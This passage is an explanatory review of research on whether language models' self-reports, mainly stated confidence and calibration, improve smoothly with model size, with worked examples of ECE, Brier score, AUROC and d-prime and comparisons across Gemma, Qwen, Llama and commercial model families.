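# Does self-report accuracy rise smoothly with model size? Uneven results across families of language models

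## What is measured, and what a model ladder can show

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People can ask a model about itself: how sure it is of an answer, what it would do in some situation, why it gave a particular reply, or whether someone has altered its workings. A self-report is an answer to such a question that a researcher can check. Its accuracy matters because a doctor who consults a model needs to know when to doubt it, and a developer who audits one wants its account of its own behaviour to be true.

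Larger models do better on most tasks, and published evidence suggests but does not establish that their self-reports are more accurate too. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found a fairly consistent link between model size and self-monitoring abilities. But the link rests on few data points, all from either models under nine billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size. How these abilities change between those two groups is largely unknown.

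### Sizes within a family

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its parameter count, which is how many numbers training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion parameters. Developers often release several sizes together under one name, as a model family. A researcher using a model ladder gives every model in a family the same test and compares the results by size.

The models in a ladder usually differ in more than size, although the appeal of a ladder is that only size seems to vary. Google's Gemma 4 family is a well-documented example of how much else can vary. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models, and for three of them "size" can mean more than one number. The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts, a network containing many sub-networks that sends each token through only a few of them. It stores 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8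 billion for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of its parameters every time. E2B and E4B have large lookup tables, which the "effective" parameter counts in their names leave out.

| Model | Total parameters | Effective or active | Audio in training data | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Tau2 telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5B | 2.3B | yes | 43.4 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| E4B | 8B | 4.5B | yes | 58.6 | 44.0 | 18.4 |
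| 12B | 12B | 12B | yes | 78.8 | 74.0 | 54.4 |
| 26B-A4B | 26B | 3.8B | no | 82.3 | 72.0 | 43.0 |
| 31B | 31B | 31B | no | 84.3 | 76.0 | 69.3 |

The last three columns give scores on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), IFBench (instruction following), and customer-service tasks for a telephone company. When the models are ordered by total size, the GPQA Diamond scores rise at every step. Sorting the same five models by the parameters they use per token moves the 26B-A4B model to second place, and the scores no longer rise steadily, running 43.4, 82.3, 58.6, 78.8, 84.3. On the other two benchmarks, the 26B-A4B model causes a dip even when the models are ordered by total size, scoring below the 12B model by 2 points on IFBench and 11 on the telecom tasks. A dip at that point in a self-report curve would therefore need no special explanation in terms of self-knowledge.

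The models also differ in ways that are easier to miss. The 12B model takes in raw images and sound directly, while the others use separate encoders for them. The Gemma Team also offers quantized versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. E2B and E4B have a mobile format that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit numbers, while the three larger models have a 4-bit format. Anyone comparing the quantized versions is therefore comparing heavily compressed small models with less compressed large ones. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the loss of quality as minimal, which may well be right for general use, but it does not measure the effect on self-reports.

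Larger models in a family can also be trained on more text. Google trained the 27B model of the previous generation, Gemma 3, on 14 trillion tokens and the 4B model on 4 trillion.

Then there is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. In ordinary training a model sees a stretch of text and learns to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. In distillation, as *Gemma 2* (2024) defines it, the small model (the student) learns to match the whole set of probabilities that a large model (the teacher) assigns to the possible next tokens. Writing P_T and P_S for the probabilities of teacher and student, and x_c for the text so far, training minimizes

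−Σ_x P_T(x | x_c) log P_S(x | x_c).

A student model that copies a teacher's probabilities also copies the teacher's uncertainty, so it may report high confidence on questions that it answers less accurately than the teacher does.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a popular choice for ladder experiments, did not all receive the same post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 32B model and the 235B flagship went through a four-stage process built around reinforcement learning. The five smaller dense models and the 30B mixture of experts learned first from answers written by teacher models, and then by writing their own answers while training pulled their token probabilities toward those of the 32B or 235B model. The Qwen Team reports that this method took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage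 process and gave better results. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the six dense sizes, from 0.6B to 32B, as a "smooth continuum" for studying the effect of parameter count. That is a fair description of the parameter counts, but the largest of the six was post-trained differently from the other five.

The recipe for the post-trained Qwen3 models therefore changes between 14B and 32B, so a jump or dip in the curve there could come from either the size or the recipe. The base models, the versions before post-training, make a cleaner ladder because they all went through the same three stages of pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens. But a base model has learned only to continue text, so it is awkward to ask it about itself.

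### What a self-report has to match

Self-reports differ in what a researcher checks them against, and it would be a mistake to expect one curve for all of them.

The most familiar check uses the correctness of the model's own answer. The model either answers a question and states its confidence, or reviews a solution and reports whether it contains an error. Researchers then score the report against an answer key.

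Self-reports can also be checked against the model's later behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. In one task, the model must name the word that will appear at a given position, from first to tenth, in a reply it has not yet written. It must answer without writing out any reasoning, since otherwise it could write the reply and count. In a longer-range task, the model predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose, and the researchers compare this prediction with its average choice over ten runs in which it does reason step by step.

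A self-report can also concern the causes of an answer. These reports are harder to check, and a model may invent a fluent but false explanation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Most likely, it was reproducing the way human writers describe their work. A better test needs a cause that the experimenter knows. Comșa and Shanahan used the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. When the temperature was low, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly judged that it was probably low, based on the consistency of its own recent text. Naphade and colleagues also test a known cause. They show the model one of its own replies and five wordings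 of a question, and the model must pick the wording that produced the reply. Guessing succeeds one time in five.

Finally, in edit detection, the experimenter changes either the text of the model's earlier turns or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and tests whether the model detects the change. The experimenter made the change, so they know the correct answer. The arithmetic below shows why the test must also include runs with no change.

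Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. A model could describe its own habits correctly just because its training data described similar models. For this reason, Naphade and colleagues also have other models predict each model's behaviour. If the other models do as well as the model itself, there is no evidence that it has special access to its own internal states. They also distinguish reports about behaviour from reports about parameters and activations, since a model may be good at one and very poor at the other.

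### Measures of accuracy

Suppose model A answers 100 questions and states a confidence each time. On 50 of them it states 90% and gets 40 right. On the other 50 it states 60% and gets 20 right.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Model A is overconfident in both groups, since its 90% corresponds to 80% and its 60% to 40%. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

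ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. Model B states 60% confidence on each of the 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its ECE is therefore zero, but its stated confidence is useless for telling which answers to trust.

Model B lacks discrimination, the ability of a report to separate two kinds of trial, here right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 50% of the possible pairs and equal confidence in about 42%, so the AUROC is 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71. For model B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value that guessing would give.

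The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. Over all 100 answers, model A averages 0.225 and model B 0.24, so A has the better Brier score even though B has the better ECE on the same data.

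On a model ladder, the Brier score can improve steadily with size because larger models know more, even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions the model gets right. For model A that is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24. A larger model that gets 90% right and always states 90% scores 0.09, even though it discriminates no better than model B. Liu and colleagues warn that AUROC also depends partly on performance on the underlying task, and that ECE changes with how the confidences are grouped.

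For edit detection the basic quantities are the hit rate, the share of altered trials on which the model says that something was altered, and the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered trials on which it says the same. A model that says yes every time has a perfect hit rate and has detected nothing. The statistic d-prime (d′) puts the two rates together:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

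where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Imagine a small model with 70 hits in 100 altered trials and 40 false alarms in 100 unaltered ones. Its d′ is 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.78. A larger sibling has only 50 hits but 10 false alarms, and its d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. A chart of hit rates alone would show detection getting worse with size. In fact the larger model discriminates better and is merely slower to say yes. (When a rate is exactly 0 or 1 the formula gives infinity, and researchers usually adjust the counts by half a trial.) A forced choice, in which the model must pick the altered item out of several, also keeps a habit of saying yes from helping.

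Meta-d′, a measure related to d′, helps correct for task performance. It expresses how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, in the same units as the d′ for the task itself. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. At 1, confidence uses all the information that went into the answers, and below 1 some of that information is lost.

### How much of a zigzag is noise

Every one of these figures comes from a limited number of trials. For a proportion p measured on n independent trials, the standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is

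√(p(1 − p)/n),

and an approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for the older Qwen2.5 base models on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. They are 24.75% at 0.5B, 24.24% at 1.5B, 26.26% at 3B, 36.36% at 7B, 32.83% at 14B, 47.97% at 32B and 45.88% at 72B, so the curve changes direction four times. Nearly all of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198, the size of the test's Diamond subset, so this calculation assumes n = 198. For the 7B model, p is 0.364, the standard error is √(0.364 × 0.636/198) = 0.034, and the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 43%. The 14B model answered seven fewer questions correctly, and its score of 32.8% lies well inside that interval.

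The first three models score around 25%, which is what guessing would give, so the differences between them are meaningless. The drop of about two points from 32B to 72B is also well within chance. Overall, accuracy still rises from guessing level to somewhere below 50%, including a 15-point increase between 14B and 32B that is too large to be explained by noise of this size.

The formula assumes independent trials, which repeating the same question does not provide. The Qwen Team asks its post-trained models each GPQA-Diamond question ten times and averages the results, which makes the score on those 198 questions more stable but doesn't show how the models would do on 198 others. ECE is also biased upward, because it adds up gaps regardless of sign, so chance errors never cancel. A perfectly calibrated model with 20 answers in a group at 70% confidence will show a gap of about 0.08 in that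 group on average. Any ladder with few questions per group will therefore make models of every size look worse calibrated than they are.

### Shapes of a curve

As model size increases, self-report accuracy can rise, fall or stay flat. It can also change direction once, forming a U or an inverted U, or more than once, forming a zigzag. Curves that change direction are called non-monotonic. Two model sizes can show only a slope, while a U of either kind needs at least three sizes and a zigzag at least four. A flat stretch is ambiguous, because a test that is too hard or too easy will flatten any curve.

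Performance can also fall with model size on tasks other than self-report. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested those 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters. Performance fell and then rose with size on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose on one. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models do worse than smaller ones. These made up 4% to 11% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, but any problem-by-problem search will find some reversals by chance.

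Unevenness is also common on tasks that nobody chose for it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed 46 ordinary tasks from an earlier study, plotting performance against how well each model predicts text, which is closely related to model size. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the rest, it fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. An uneven self-report curve is therefore weak evidence of anything peculiar to self-report unless the same models improve smoothly on comparable ordinary tasks.

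The shape of the curve can also depend more on the test than on the models. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the curve was non-monotonic in one set of experiments but rose cleanly in the other, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one group's models were too similar in ability to show the trend that appeared across the other group's wider range of models.

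## Stated confidence across model sizes

Researchers who expect calibration to improve with size usually cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). This Anthropic study used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were pretrained on the same 850 billion tokens, which makes the comparison across sizes cleaner than most.

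In their main experiments, Kadavath and colleagues gave each model questions with lettered options and measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token, rather than asking it to state a confidence. A model that puts 0.7 on "(B)" has a confidence of 0.7 in B. On the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, ECE fell with size in almost all cases, and it fell further when the prompt contained a few solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the larger models were not better calibrated merely because they were right more often.

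The result depended heavily on format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the whole answer instead of a letter, and much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52B model chose that option too rarely, and putting twenty solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback also looked badly miscalibrated.

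Two further experiments come closer to self-report. In the first, the model answered a question, then saw its answer again and judged it "True" or "False". The probability it put on "True" was well calibrated when the prompt included examples, but poorly calibrated and typically near 50% without them. Performance on this task improved with model size in almost all cases, but the Brier score did not improve on a set of programming problems. The small models' programs were nearly always wrong, so a small model could get a good Brier score by judging them all "False".

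In the second experiment, the model had to predict whether it would get a question right before answering it. Kadavath and colleagues first had it state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early trials and instead trained an extra numerical output. On trivia questions like those used in training, this output was well calibrated in the larger models and less so in the smallest. On other tasks it was often poorly calibrated, mostly because it was underconfident. They also used two 12B models with different training data to test whether the predictions reflected what the model knew or only the question itself. The predictions reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but not much. Model A's average prediction was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B did. Model B's was 0.477 on questions that only B answered correctly and 0.409 on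 those that only A did.

The 2022 evidence for improvement with size comes mostly from the token probabilities of base models. Chat model users instead see a confidence number that the model writes, which can behave quite differently from token probabilities.

### Accuracy climbing toward a fixed confidence

The clearest recent comparison of stated confidence across model sizes is Shen (2026), *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen gave eleven instruction-tuned models from three families two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (grade-school science questions) and TruthfulQA, and asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that tended to answer A would have scored well. Shen shuffled the options before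 testing the models.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
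| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

Across both tests, ECE fell on 15 of the 16 steps from one model size to the next, as expected. However, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. A 1B Gemma model was right about a quarter of the time but stated nearly as much confidence as the 12B model. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose toward a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more.

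The table allows a rough check on this. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, the sum equals its average confidence. Across the 22 combinations of model and test, accuracy ranges from 22% to 92%, while the sum ranges only from 79% to 98%.

The same sum helps explain the one step where calibration worsens, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B on ARC. The sum rises from 0.875 to 0.979, which is more than the 8.5-point gain in accuracy, so ECE rises by 0.019. On TruthfulQA, the sum rises from 0.841 to 0.979 at the same step, and ECE improves by only 0.023 despite a 16-point gain in accuracy. The 3B model seems to be more confident than the next smaller and next larger Qwen2.5 models. The worsening on ARC might not hold up on a second set of questions,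 because with 1,271 questions the 0.019 difference is only about one standard error.

Now take the mechanism to its limit. Suppose that every model in a family states 85% on every answer. All the answers then fall into one group, and with accuracy p,

ECE = |0.85 − p|.

The Brier score for a constant confidence c is c² + p(1 − 2c), which for c = 0.85 is 0.7225 − 0.7p. Four sizes with rising accuracy would give these results:

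| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.408 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.233 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.128 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.058 |

ECE falls to zero at the third size and then rises, so a chart of it would show calibration improving and then getting worse, even though the self-report is the same at every size. Stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in any model in this family, so AUROC is 0.5 throughout. The Brier score improves linearly with accuracy, as it does for any constant confidence above one half.

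Where the curve turns depends on how hard the test is. If the same four models took a harder test and scored 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, their ECE would fall steadily from 0.60 to 0.05. On an easy test with scores of 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, it would rise steadily from 0 to 0.13. The same family, with the same stated confidence, can therefore produce a falling, rising or U-shaped curve. Shen's models are mostly on the falling part, since even the best models' accuracy did not clearly exceed their stated confidence.

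Models adjust their confidence to the question, though often not by enough. The result is overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a study of eleven models. Most were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The one exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the tested models whose sizes are public. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam.

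Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which the difficulty of each question is known. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables give the true probability. For predictions that had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average, while the true figure was under 10%. Michael and colleagues then regressed overconfidence on difficulty to measure how rigid each model's stated confidence was. A model that guessed well but stated the same confidence for every range would have a coefficient close to 1. The coefficient was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for the 70B model, so the larger model was only slightly less rigid despite having almost nine times the parameters. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged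 0.17.

### When the order of sizes reverses

If ECE depends on how accuracy compares with confidence, it should be able to rise with model size on one task and fall on another within the same family. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B on two tasks. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

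| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: accuracy | 85.5% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Inference: average probability | 84.9% | 83.2% | 80.2% |
| Inference: ECE | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.110 |
| Inference: average stated confidence | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.8% |
| Paraphrase: accuracy | 89.0% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| Paraphrase: average probability | 90.4% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Paraphrase: ECE | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
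| Paraphrase: average stated confidence | 99.0% | 98.8% | 93.8% |

The smallest model has the lowest expected calibration error on inference and the largest has the highest, but on paraphrases the largest has the lowest. Rai and colleagues conclude that model size and calibration have no consistent relationship.

But their ECE is calculated from the probability that the model's final layer gives to the chosen class, not the confidence that the model states. The table shows that on inference, accuracy rises with size while the average probability falls, so the gap between them grows from 0.6 points to 5.1 and then to 10.9. This gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE for the 13B and 70B models, which are underconfident. The Brier score still improves with size on this task, from 0.220 to 0.190 to 0.170.

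On both tasks, the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy shrinks at each step up in size. The 7B and 13B models' stated confidence was about 99% almost regardless of the question. The 70B model's averaged 90% on inference, where it was right 91% of the time, and 94% on paraphrases, where it was right 92% of the time. Averages can hide errors that cancel, so this doesn't prove that the 70B model is well calibrated on individual answers. But it does show that the reversal between tasks found with the other kind of confidence doesn't occur with stated confidence, even on the same models and tasks. The result also differs from Shen's pattern, because here stated confidence did fall in the largest model.

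Stated confidence can also rise faster than accuracy as models get larger. On LifeEval, Llama 3.1 70B scored 5 points higher than the 8B model, but its average stated confidence was 12 points higher, at 72% compared with 60%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, at 0.185 compared with 0.142.

### Uneven gains in wider comparisons

Results on medical image questions look mixed at first. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models that take both images and text, ranging from 2B to 38B parameters, on three sets of questions about radiology images. They measured calibration with the adaptive calibration error (ACE), a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. Calibration improved in 8 of the 15 steps up in size within a family and worsened in the other 7, about what chance would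 produce.

Byun and colleagues counted only five steps in size, each once for yes-or-no and similar closed questions, once for open questions, and once for both together. The combined results mostly repeat the open ones. Without them, calibration improved in 6 of 10 comparisons. Byun and colleagues measured confidence by having the model answer each question 20 times and checking how often the answers agreed, so this was again not stated confidence.

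They also asked the models to state a confidence, and the results for the plainest prompt are these:

| Family | Sizes | ACE, closed questions | ACE, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 8B, 32B | 0.199, 0.180, 0.166 | 0.411, 0.363, 0.321 |
| InternVL3 | 2B, 8B, 38B | 0.192, 0.176, 0.164 | 0.421, 0.352, 0.406 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7B, 34B | 0.371, 0.241 | 0.539, 0.551 |

Stated confidence improved on 8 of the 10 steps, including all five on closed questions. The larger exception is InternVL3 on open questions, between 8B and 38B. In the runs with repeated answers, accuracy on those questions fell from 54% for the 8B model to 44% for the 38B model. If a model gets worse at the task but stays about as confident, its calibration error rises.

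The wording of the prompt can matter as much as model size. Top-K, one of the alternative prompts, asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each. With that prompt, ACE for the same InternVL3 models on the same closed questions was 0.213, 0.155 and 0.406, instead of falling slightly with each increase in size.

In automated grading, too, stated confidence and token probabilities changed differently with model size. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven models decide whether students' science answers met a marking criterion and say how sure they were. They compared the average of three models between 4B and 20B with that of four between 70B and 120B, so the comparison is between two mixed groups, not a series of sizes from one family. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.197 in the smaller group to 0.142 in the larger.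 Nearly all of the improvement came from two sets of short answers, while on long chemistry answers the ECE fell only from 0.162 to 0.150. The ECE of token probabilities was worse in the larger group on two of the three sets.

These graders don't fit the fixed-confidence account very well. On SciEntsBank, one of the short-answer sets, accuracy differed by only 3.4 points between the groups, but ECE fell by 0.087. Most of that fall must come from the confidences, which were either lower or better matched to the accuracy at each level. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B may account for much of the fall, since it had the lowest average ECE of any model, at 0.100. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scale improves accuracy more than calibration.

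The trend is weaker still when averaged over many methods. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) applied ten ways of estimating confidence to eleven models from five families, with known sizes from 7B to 123B. Stated confidence was one method, and the rest used token probabilities, internal activations or a second model. They mainly examined whether a confidence estimate stays the same when someone rewords the prompt and changes when the answer's meaning changes. Scores on these properties improved mildly with size, and often inconsistently across methods and families. ECE, Brier score and AUROC also improved on the whole, but less than earlier work had led them to expect. Xia and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found stronger trends because they often looked at only one or two methods.

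Their results also show that any figure for stated confidence depends heavily on the choice of questions. Averaged over all the models, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about often obscure people and things. That difference of 0.46 is about as large as the change in ECE over Shen's largest step in size, from Gemma 3 1B to 4B on ARC.

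Commercial models extend the comparison to larger models, although their makers don't disclose sizes, so only product tiers indicate which model is larger. For *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and tested 15 commercial models on them three times each. Some questions required precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

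| Larger and smaller model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.124, 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Flash-Lite | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Nano | 0.131, 0.133 | 0.091, 0.083 |

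The larger model has the better Brier score in all six pairs, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues count scale as a predictor of good calibration. However, the smaller model has the better ECE in three of the pairs. The larger model is also more accurate in all six, so some of its Brier score advantage comes from answering more questions correctly.

The evidence for the three reversals in ECE is weak. For Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, the difference is no bigger than the variation between runs. For Claude 4.5, it is 0.031, well above that variation, but an accuracy near 75% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.03.

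Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, had a larger effect than the step in size from Nano to Mini. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard setting, while the scores for Nano and Mini differed by 0.002. At low effort, the full-size GPT-5 did worse than both smaller models.

### How training changes the curve

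Developers can also train models to state their confidence accurately, which can completely change how this accuracy varies with model size. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on mathematics problems. Each model wrote a solution, discussed what might be wrong with it and gave a confidence between 0 and 1.

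The standard method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so being wrong at 95% costs no more than being wrong at 5%. A second method, RLCR, adds a penalty for bad confidence. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

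a − (q − a)².

A wrong answer stated at 0.9 then earns −0.81, and one stated at 0.1 earns −0.01. A third method, DCPO, rewards the solution and the confidence separately. It pulls the confidence toward a mixture of whether the answer is correct and the model's success rate over its attempts at that problem. Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, replaces the written number with the relative probability of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low.

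| Training | ECE: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Accuracy: 1.7B, 4B, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.531, 0.468, 0.474 | 26.8%, 42.5%, 44.0% |
| GRPO | 0.391, 0.221, 0.174 | 46.0%, 66.0%, 71.7% |
| RLCR | 0.145, 0.186, 0.167 | 49.4%, 66.3%, 68.2% |
| DCPO | 0.203, 0.220, 0.222 | 50.1%, 65.1%, 71.5% |
| CREDO | 0.115, 0.116, 0.094 | 51.4%, 68.9%, 75.3% |

The GRPO and RLCR models were trained from the same three released models. Under GRPO, calibration improves with each increase in model size. Under RLCR, the smallest model is the best calibrated and the middle one the worst. Whether self-report appears to improve with size therefore depends on the training method.

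Accuracy plus ECE, the limit on average confidence used for Shen's models, also applies here. For the GRPO models it is 0.85, 0.88 and 0.89, which fits the familiar pattern of accuracy rising toward a nearly constant confidence. For the RLCR models it is 0.64, 0.85 and 0.85. The 1.7B model can't have stated more than 64% confidence on average, so the penalty must have made it much less confident. Such a penalty has most to correct in a model that is often wrong. At 8B it made almost no difference in this run, with an ECE of 0.167 against 0.174.

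All of these figures come from a single training run per model and method, with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). Fan and colleagues repeated only the 8B runs, with two more seeds. Over the three seeds, the ECE was 0.199 ± 0.027 for GRPO and 0.159 ± 0.012 for RLCR. If the smaller models vary about as much, the GRPO improvement from 1.7B to 4B is far too large to be chance, but its further improvement at 8B could be chance. The 0.041 rise in ECE under RLCR from 1.7B to 4B may well be real. The 0.019 fall from 4B to 8B is too small to distinguish from chance, as is every difference in the DCPO row.

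A model might write a confidence of 0.8 on one attempt and 0.9 on the next, and this randomness could distort the curve. Fan and colleagues therefore also averaged over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The RLCR curve kept its shape, at 0.152, 0.191 and 0.164.

Calibration learned by training on one kind of problem may also not carry over to another. Fan and colleagues used RLCR to train an 8B model, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on programming problems was 0.075 after training on programming but 0.228 after training on mathematics.

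The trend across model sizes can change even without retraining. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each confidence, log(c/(1 − c)), by a constant T. With T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.71. Kadavath and colleagues found that this value of T largely corrected the probabilities of their models trained on human feedback, on three different tests. The method is more limited for the smallest models in Shen's series. Dividing positive log-odds by T leaves them positive, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. A model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time therefore keeps an ECE of at least 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA, that minimum is 0.276, and the best temperature Shen found left the ECE at 0.283.

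Platt scaling avoids this problem by adding a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them. Shen fitted it separately for each model and test, using 200 questions set aside for fitting. On ARC, the five Qwen2.5 models then had ECEs of 0.022, 0.091, 0.015, 0.026 and 0.033, from smallest to largest. The smallest model, which got a third of the questions right, was now slightly better calibrated than the largest, which got more than nine in ten right. Platt scaling doesn't change the order in which a model ranks its answers, so the 0.5B model was no better than before at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

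## Recognizing one's own wrong answers

Shen's corrected 0.5B model shows why the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones needs separate tests. Researchers either ask a model whether it stands by each answer or compare its confidence on right and wrong answers. These tests can give curves of different shapes for the same models.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions divided into six tasks. After each answer, the model had to say whether it wanted to keep or withdraw it. The main score is the withdraw delta:

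Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

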